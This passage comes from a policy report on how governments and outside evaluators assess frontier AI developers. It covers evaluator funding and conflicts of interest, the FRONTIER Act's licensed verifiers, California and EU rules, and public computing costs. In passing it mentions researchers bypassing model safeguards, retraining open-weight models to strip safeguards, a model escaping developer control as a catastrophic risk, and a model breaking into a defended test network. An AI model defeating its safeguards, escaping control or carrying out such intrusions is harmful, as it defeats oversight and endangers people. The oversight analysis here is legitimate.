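Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak frankly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

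The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to punish an employee who sends confidential files to an outsider by an insecure route, even if the outsider is an invited evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Either way, other employees will probably say less to METR if they think they could lose their jobs for talking to it, and the evaluators will not know what they have missed.

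OpenAI's system of approved contacts, announced five weeks later, could help employees by making clear whom they may talk to and about what, but it also lets the company choose who explains its mistakes. A safer arrangement would protect any employee who answers an evaluator's questions in good faith and require the company to take complaints about leaks to someone other than the employee's managers.

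### Who pays the evaluators

Nonprofit evaluators generally try not to take fees from the companies they test. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million promised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. It has declined payment for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. Transluce says neither it nor its staff are taking payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will cover the compute and provide devices and a workspace.

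Free use can save an evaluator a lot of money. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tasks 20 times each on a model, at a normal price of $10 per attempt. The 10,000 attempts would cost $100,000, and testing 12 models a year this way would cost $1.2 million, enough to pay for three of the government experts in the earlier illustration at $350,000 each. A nonprofit that refuses fees but accepts free use could still face a large bill if a developer withdrew its support.

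Donors can have interests in AI companies too. Apollo began with philanthropic grants, including some from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. An official weighing Apollo's findings, including those from its work for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, should know about this connection, although it does not mean that the funder influences them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, for allowing the stakes that evaluators' donors hold in AI companies to go undisclosed.

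Goodfire's commercial ties are easier to see. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and it now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's analysis may well make the models safer, but a government should give it less weight as an outside check.

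Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 13 times the $15 million appropriated for CAISI. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. If Anthropic follows through, a single developer could have more influence than the US government over what kind of evaluation gets done.

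### Who works for the evaluators

Many evaluators have worked for developers or hope to. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to recuse itself. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

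Bak-Coleman shows how standard disclosures can miss such ties. AEF-1 includes a question about whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. METR's team could correctly answer "no" even though one member was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. A second METR employee had left OpenAI before joining a team that evaluated it. Scientific journals commonly ask about ties from the past few years as well as current ones, and one that Bak-Coleman cites asks about the previous 48 months.

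METR did disclose the job talks elsewhere in its report, so readers could take them into account. Under section 208, an American official in the same position would have had to step aside. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule fairly easily, since a team of six could normally replace one member. OpenAI's agreements include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. These might help, but a company could also use a cooling-off period to stop an experienced evaluator from working for its competitors.

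People also move from outside testers to developers. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked for outside testers in 2025, Korbak at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo. Such moves can improve a company's safety work, and former insiders help evaluators navigate a developer's systems. But when company safety teams, nonprofits and the government all draw on the same small group of people, those people are likely to share assumptions about which dangers matter, and a government that consults all three may not get independent opinions.

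### University researchers

Most university researchers have no agreement with a developer. They test the public version of a model as ordinary customers, bound by the company's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid users to bypass its safety measures, but researchers must try to bypass them to find out whether they work. The company may tolerate the research, but it can close the researcher's account during a study.

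The law offers researchers some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover a study of whether a model gives biased advice or helps with dangerous biology, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on AI models from a copyright law against breaking digital locks, after the Copyright Office found that the researchers' main problems came from other sources, such as the companies' control over accounts.

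*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, an independent body such as a university could vouch for applicants, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea. Companies give up little by making such a promise, but they can withdraw it if it is voluntary. A law would be more dependable if it defined good faith clearly enough to exclude someone who finds a jailbreak and sells it.

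Even with legal protection, researchers would have access only to the public model. Developers give some researchers free credits, and OpenAI has run a programme offering each successful applicant up to $1,000 in credits. At the $10 an attempt assumed above, that would cover at most 100 of the 10,000 attempts in the illustration. OpenAI also chooses which projects to support. If public grants paid for access, developers would no longer make that choice, but they would still receive the money and could still refuse to sell access.

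Developers also influence universities through money and jobs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science professors whose funding could be traced at four leading North American universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures suggest that a government will find few professors who understand frontier models and have no tie to a developer, though they don't prove that professors soften their findings.

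Unlike embedded evaluators, academics sign no confidentiality agreement to use a public model, so they can publish everything they find and other researchers can repeat the test. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers seek data without relying on a company's goodwill. They apply to a national regulator, which can order a very large online platform to provide it. The law was written for social media, search engines and similar services, but legislators could adapt the procedure to AI models.

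### When every evaluator needs the same permission

Many evaluators may be harder to influence than one because they use different methods, rely on different donors and can check one another's work. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each evaluator who sees the right records has a 30% chance of noticing it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one will find it is 83% with five evaluators and 97% with ten.

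If there were also a 50% chance that the developer withheld those records from everyone, five evaluators would find the flaw about 42% of the time and ten about 49%. Adding more evaluators could never raise the figure above 50%, but a legal right to the records would let the original five find the flaw 83% of the time.

The evaluators may not be fully independent of one another either. They compete for invitations, so each has some reason to be more accommodating to the companies than the others are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but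 fewer people would be able to notice when one company takes a precaution that another has skipped.

Evaluators can gain some bargaining power by agreeing on minimum terms. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused to work without the right to describe redactions, a developer that wanted a respected evaluator's name on its report would have to accept that term. Some companies could still hire a consulting firm that asked for less. The refusals that Transluce plans to publish may be more useful to governments, because they would show officials what to ask for.

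A government with the legal power to demand documents could then follow up on an evaluator's report. The European Commission already has this power over developers under Article 91 of the AI Act, and it might use it to request the unredacted report or the evidence behind a redaction. This would combine the evaluator's expertise with the Commission's legal right to see the material. In the United States, officials would for now have to rely on the company's voluntary cooperation.

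## Assessors licensed, appointed or contracted by government

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A government could decide who is qualified to assess a frontier developer and require the developer to cooperate. The developer could then no longer exclude every critic, though it might still choose and pay its assessor from among those approved. The government would need to be able to tell good assessors from bad ones.

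The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would license private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) and require a separate yearly audit. The European Commission can already appoint experts to test models on its behalf. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants the Pentagon to give such work to research centres that the government already funds.

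| | IVO (FRONTIER Act) | Yearly auditor (FRONTIER Act) | EU independent expert | Federally funded research centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The Commission | The Defense Department |
| Who pays? | Unspecified, but probably the developer | The developer | The Commission | The sponsoring agency |
| Who receives the findings? | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time | The developer, which publishes a redacted version | The Commission | The agencies that make the decision |
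| Who can dismiss the assessor? | The Commerce Department can revoke its licence; the developer can probably switch | The developer | The Commission | The sponsoring agency |
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed | Not passed | In force | Proposed |

### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its strictest rules to "very large" frontier developers, meaning those that over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire an IVO to judge whether its safeguards against catastrophic risks are adequate. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

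A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill's passage. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would also have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licences.

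The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO seriously failed to follow it, or if the IVO's methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if it lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer did not carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to record every weakness they find, though some might fill their reports with minor ones to protect themselves.

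A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff. The IVO's work would cover models used only inside the company, which Transluce, for example, may study at OpenAI but not write about. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so officials would not have to wait for the company to review a draft. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough.

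An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. Refusing an IVO access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first IVO received its licence six months later, developers would have until about the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

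### Who chooses and pays the IVO

The bill does not specify who pays an IVO or whether a developer may dismiss it. Since the developer must hire the IVO, the developer would probably pay it and could switch to another when the contract ended. If six developers counted as very large and three IVOs had two clients each, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. It would therefore have a reason to avoid displeasing either client.

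An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Checking an assessor's work by repeating a six-month study of an AI company would also be much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney a second time.

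The under secretary could probably write conflict-of-interest rules that require long contracts, or a public explanation when a developer changes its IVO. Assigning IVOs at random would probably need a change to the bill.

The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might be unable to get insurance against a billion-dollar accident and would refuse the work. But under this bill, a merely careless IVO would risk little except the loss of its licence. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", though that accountability would come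 almost entirely from the government.

### The yearly audit and the GAO report

The bill's yearly audit would cover more companies, because it applies to any frontier developer that over three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough, but the auditor would check only whether the developer followed it, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

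The auditor would not need a licence. The developer could choose any competent firm, as long as neither had a financial interest in the other and the fee did not depend on the result. These conditions would apparently prevent Anthropic from hiring Goodfire, in which it has invested. Anthropic's joint spending with Accenture on evaluation might be harder to classify.

Auditors could see everything they reasonably needed, but the developer could make them work on its premises and stop them from copying documents or taking notes. The developer would publish a redacted report within 30 days. The bill is inconsistent about which version officials would get. One clause would send the under secretary the redacted report, while another would require an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publication.

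The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. It would also recommend ways to make them more independent. This is a useful safeguard because the GAO does not answer to the department that grants the licences. But the first report would be due a year after the bill passed, when there might be hardly any IVOs to study. The GAO also would not have to examine the unlicensed auditors who carry out the yearly audits.

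### The bill's prospects

The sponsors drew the bill from the wider Great American AI Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees that day and no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

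OpenAI supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argues that federal rules could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He wants such rules to cover only a handful of well-funded companies, as the bill's spending tests roughly would.

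OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer a federal law. The bill would stop states from setting their own audit requirements for developers, so the company would face one set of rules instead of several. Its security arguments may still be right, because fifty states would struggle to each vet the people who will see a developer's most sensitive files.

### State laws on outside audits

California has so far done more to regulate auditors of AI models than to require developers to use them. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach.

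On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by the start of 2028 for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs). The company being assessed may pay the IVO, at market rates and regardless of the result, but the IVO's operations and management must be independent of that company.

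SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, but they may want to. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit as evidence, though not as proof that the company acted properly. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill, which Fathom originated, would have created a new state AI commission. The final law gives the job to the existing Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The companies that the IVOs will assess will therefore provide some of the knowledge the state needs to choose those IVOs.

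The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would block the compulsory independent audits that Massachusetts is considering. It would also override any audit duty that Illinois places on developers through SB 315. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, SB 315 is one of the state measures that OpenAI wants Congress to turn into federal law. SB 813 might survive the Act because it places duties on IVOs and a state agency, not on developers.

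### Experts appointed by the European Commission

When the European Commission uses its power to inspect a model, it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The experts work for the Commission, and the developer has no part in choosing or paying them.

The European Commission's July regulation provides several ways to find these experts. The Commission can invite applications and keep a standing list, then pick someone from it without a new competition. It can also hire experts through ordinary public procurement, or directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which can have up to 60 specialists. Appointing panel members is probably the quickest option in an emergency.

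Before each appointment, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also review the expert's contracts from at least the previous 12 months with the company under investigation and any other AI provider. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must check how they would protect a developer's secrets.

A contract within those 12 months does not disqualify an expert. This flexibility may be necessary, because the people who know frontier models best have often worked with the companies that make them. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI should end around March 2027, so it would count until about March 2028. A strict ban would exclude Apollo from any Commission investigation until then, even one of a different company. METR would face a similar problem because of its work at Anthropic and OpenAI.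 But since the Commission can weigh these contracts as it likes, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has been too lenient.

A developer can object in writing to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks the required independence or expertise. This high standard of proof should prevent companies from removing a critic with a vague complaint. The Commission may also end an appointment if the expert's circumstances change or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

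When judging an expert's independence, the Commission also considers whether it has appointed that expert before. This could encourage it to rotate experts rather than rely on one firm, though each new expert would need time to learn how the investigations work.

### Federally funded research centres

The United States already has federally funded research and development centres, which do sensitive technical work for the government without selling their services to industry. Universities and nonprofits run them under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for example, works mainly on defence technology. The centres can usually pay more than the civil service, and many of their staff have security clearances.

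The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of these centres to assess frontier AI under Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake in either. The federation suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, which have experience in AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

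The federation models this division of work on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud computing services. But cloud companies normally choose and pay the firms that assess them under FedRAMP. The research centres would not depend on developers' fees, because their agreements restrict outside work.

The centres would depend on the government instead. A centre that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may hesitate to criticize a test designed by the Pentagon's own NSA, or to report a serious flaw in a model the armed forces want to use. The sponsoring agency can also decline to renew its agreement. These pressures differ from a developer's, so the centres would still be a useful check on companies, but a weaker one on the agencies. The federation's other proposal, for NIST to publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners", would at least let outsiders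 see whether officials had followed their own rules.

The centres also have some ties to the industry. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the centres the federation names, published a paper with OpenAI in 2024 on how to test language models' hacking abilities. Such joint work can improve the tests, but an agency should know about it before asking the same people to assess OpenAI's models. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and staff. They would still have to compete with other employers for AI specialists, and the executive order would give them no right to enter a company that declined to take part.

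### Scale AI's partnership with the government

Agencies can also buy expertise from a company. In February 2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and tests their models, announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. They would jointly design tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could have Scale run the tests on their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute.

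The arrangement suited a small agency because Scale already had the staff and software to test many models, and the institute could help shape the tests without hiring a large team. But Scale's main customers were the developers whose models it would test, and those developers could keep bad scores private.

Four months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A frontier developer now owned almost half of an evaluator that the government had presented as an independent third party. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO in this position would almost certainly lose its licence. The Commission could dismiss an expert for the same reason. A government that has let its own skills decline would struggle to use these powers, because it would have nobody to take over the dismissed supplier's tests.

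### Choosing and checking assessors

Licensing or hiring assessors requires fewer government experts than testing every model. Suppose ten organizations apply to become IVOs, each covers four risk areas, and an expert needs ten days to review each area. Reviewing the applications takes 400 person-days. If six developers' IVOs each submit two reports a year and each report takes 15 days to check, that adds 180 person-days, for a total of 580. Three full-time experts could do this in less than a year. In the earlier illustration, a government team needed the same amount of work to test about three models.

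This is the best argument for licensing. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases makes a similar point, calling outside evaluation a good way to build capacity beyond the executive branch. But each of the three experts would have great influence. If they approved an IVO with a poor biology test, every developer that hired it would be falsely reassured.

The bill also sets a standard that is hard to apply. A model's safeguards are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so officials would have to judge whether the IVO's reasoning was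 sound.

Clients' accident records would do little to distinguish good IVOs from careless ones, because catastrophes are rare. If a good IVO keeps the risk of a catastrophe among its clients at 1% a year and a careless one lets it rise to 3%, the careless IVO still has an 86% chance of going five years without one, compared with 95% for the good IVO.

The bill would let the under secretary order a second assessment to check the first. If two IVOs studied the same records and disagreed, even an official with little technical knowledge would know to ask more questions. But two IVOs might also agree because they used the same flawed method. The expert panels could help detect this, but their members would come from the same small field as the assessors, and the bill itself sets no conflict-of-interest rules for panel members.

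### The threshold of 10^26 operations

A government with few experts may prefer a rule that officials can apply without understanding how a model works. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials can apply this threshold if they know how much compute was used to train a model.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill's definition would therefore miss some of the most capable models. A company that had trained one model above the threshold would still need an IVO if it met the revenue and spending tests, but the IVO's required work would cover only models above it.

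The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the under secretary to take more efficient algorithms into account, yet greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 4 × 10^25 in 2027. The law would then no longer cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

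A developer could also train a large model for internal use and then teach a smaller one to imitate it. The bill would cover the large model but does not clearly count its compute towards the smaller one that the public uses. Officials would have trouble checking any of these figures themselves. Kaplan added that public estimates of how much compute Anthropic's models used had usually been too high.

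Lehane calls for rules based on what models can do, which would avoid some of these problems, but the government might again turn to the developers for help designing the tests and deciding which scores matter. Congress could instead apply the bill's duties to every general-purpose model from a company that meets the spending test, since accountants can check whether a company has spent $10 billion on AI. This would cover some harmless models, but an IVO could quickly set those aside.

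### The case for an industry-run regulator

Another way to get round the shortage of government experts is the industry-funded regulator that Demis Hassabis proposed, modelled on the American brokers' regulator, FINRA. Lehane also wants developers to start work on shared standards now, with or without government support, although he says the standards should complement federal rules, not replace them.

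Brokers fund FINRA, so it can pay competitive salaries. It has more than $1 billion a year to spend, compared with CAISI's $15 million. A similar body for AI could afford experts and computing power, and could update its tests without waiting for Congress. It would also see several developers' models and incidents, so it could warn one company about a problem that appeared at another. Developers have some reason to want it to be strict, because a disaster at one company could lead to harsh restrictions on all of them.

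FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency with its own expertise and more than 4,000 employees. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. Even so, FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had failed to act properly on credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. An AI regulator supervised by CAISSI would have a much weaker agency to catch its mistakes.

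An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and can usually discipline one without worrying about its own budget. If six frontier developers shared the costs of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its income. They might also agree on standards that suited them but that a new competitor could not afford to meet.

FINRA gets much of its power from the law, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. Congress could require frontier developers to join the AI body and let CAISI reject the body's rules, but CAISI would need enough experts of its own to know which rules to reject.

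## Publicly owned computing power

A government that tests an AI model needs computers to run it on. If it has none of its own, it must rent them, use a company's for free, or work on the developer's servers. The United States, Britain and the EU are spending billions on large AI computers, which could also run tests and support independent safety research. So far, most of the capacity goes to scientists and businesses for other purposes.

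### Three uses and their costs

Governments might use public compute to test finished models, support academic safety research, or train large models. The costs of these uses differ so much that a generous budget for testing would pay for almost no training.

UK AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

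Training costs far more. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and large training runs often achieve about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Suppose that renting such a chip costs $2 an hour, and that a government wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
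- 69.4 million × $2 = about $139 million

This amount is more than nine times CAISI's annual appropriation, and it pays for only one successful training run. Developers also pay for data, staff, failed runs and many smaller experiments. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

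Academic safety research needs more computing power than testing a model but less than training a new one. A university team might retrain an open-weight model on 64 chips for a week to see whether it can remove the model's safeguards.

| Use | Example | Chip-hours | Cost | Multiple of one test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Not published | $168 | 1 |
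| Safety research | Retraining an open-weight model on 64 chips for a week | 10,752 | $21,504 | 128 |
| Training | One run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | About 827,000 |

The $168 covers only the use of the model in one run, so it understates the cost of testing. Twelve runs at that price cost about $2,000. UK AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. If four people worked on it full time, at the $350,000 a year assumed earlier for a government expert, their work cost about $583,000, almost 290 times as much as the 12 runs. Both Astra models then beat the test the first time UK AISI tried them on it, so the institute will soon need to pay for a harder one.

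Repeated runs can also become expensive. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $168 each, those attempts would cost about $5 million. But for most tests, an agency would spend much more on people than on computing power.

### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent, as GovExec (2026) reports. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, says the NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

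In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. This is $7 million a year, about 1% of the $655 million for AI in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The money will pay for a website, training and coordination. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the centre will not acquire physical infrastructure, so NAIRR will still depend on machines owned by federal laboratories, universities and companies.

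Those machines are small by industry standards. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts their combined capacity at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. If that is their peak and they achieve 40% of it, together they would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations. NAIRR allocates time monthly, which is reasonable for a university project but too slow for an agency that has 21 days to test a model.

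NAIRR's first 35 projects covered topics including AI safety, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) does not give the share of computing time that went to AI safety. OpenAI made the clearest commitment to safety at the launch, offering up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. A researcher who used those credits to study OpenAI's models would have depended on OpenAI for both the models and the means to run them.

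The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is far larger. President Trump created it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) puts federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), so about 6% succeeded.

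The Department of Energy plans a supercomputer called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and another called Equinox with 10,000, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Even at the speed assumed above, which is slow for a Blackwell chip, Solstice could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days if it did nothing else. Genesis projects include early detection of biological threats, but also faster weapons design and autonomous laboratories. The department has not said how much of the computing time, if any, will go to testing frontier models.

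Even a small share of Solstice would make a difference. One per cent is 1,000 chips, which could supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 815 of the week-long retraining experiments in the table. At $2 per chip-hour, that computing time would be worth $17.5 million, more than CAISSI's whole appropriation.

Congress may not pay for all the planned machines. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for a new office to support them. The office received no funding in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, says the money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen energy. Zhang lists three machines, while the White House budget mentions seven. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the House had signalled it would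 leave the money out and the Senate had not decided.

The same request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, including cuts to some mathematics and computing research. If Congress agreed to both, the laboratories would have more chips but probably fewer scientists able to use them for new research.

### California, Britain and the EU

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud that has not yet been built. The cloud would preferably be at the University of California, and the consortium must report by 1 January 2027. This work can go ahead only if the legislature funds it. The law lists safe AI among the project's aims but reserves no computing time for safety research.

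Britain's AI Research Resource, by contrast, already runs large machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. Dawn in Cambridge began with about 1,000 Intel chips. The government has promised a further £1 billion to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030. Researchers can apply for small grants of up to 10,000 chip-hours, roughly enough for one of the retraining experiments described above.

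Owning a machine can be cheaper than renting one if it stays busy. Isambard-AI cost about $299 million. If all its chips ran continuously for five years, they would supply 239 million chip-hours at $1.25 each, excluding electricity and staff. If they were busy only 60% of the time, each hour of use would cost $2.09, slightly more than the assumed rent.

The British government promised UK AISI priority access to the resource in 2023. This promise is the most explicit link between public compute and government testing in any of the five programmes. The government does not publish the institute's share, but if UK AISI used a tenth of Isambard-AI all year, it would have 4.8 million chip-hours, worth about $9.5 million.

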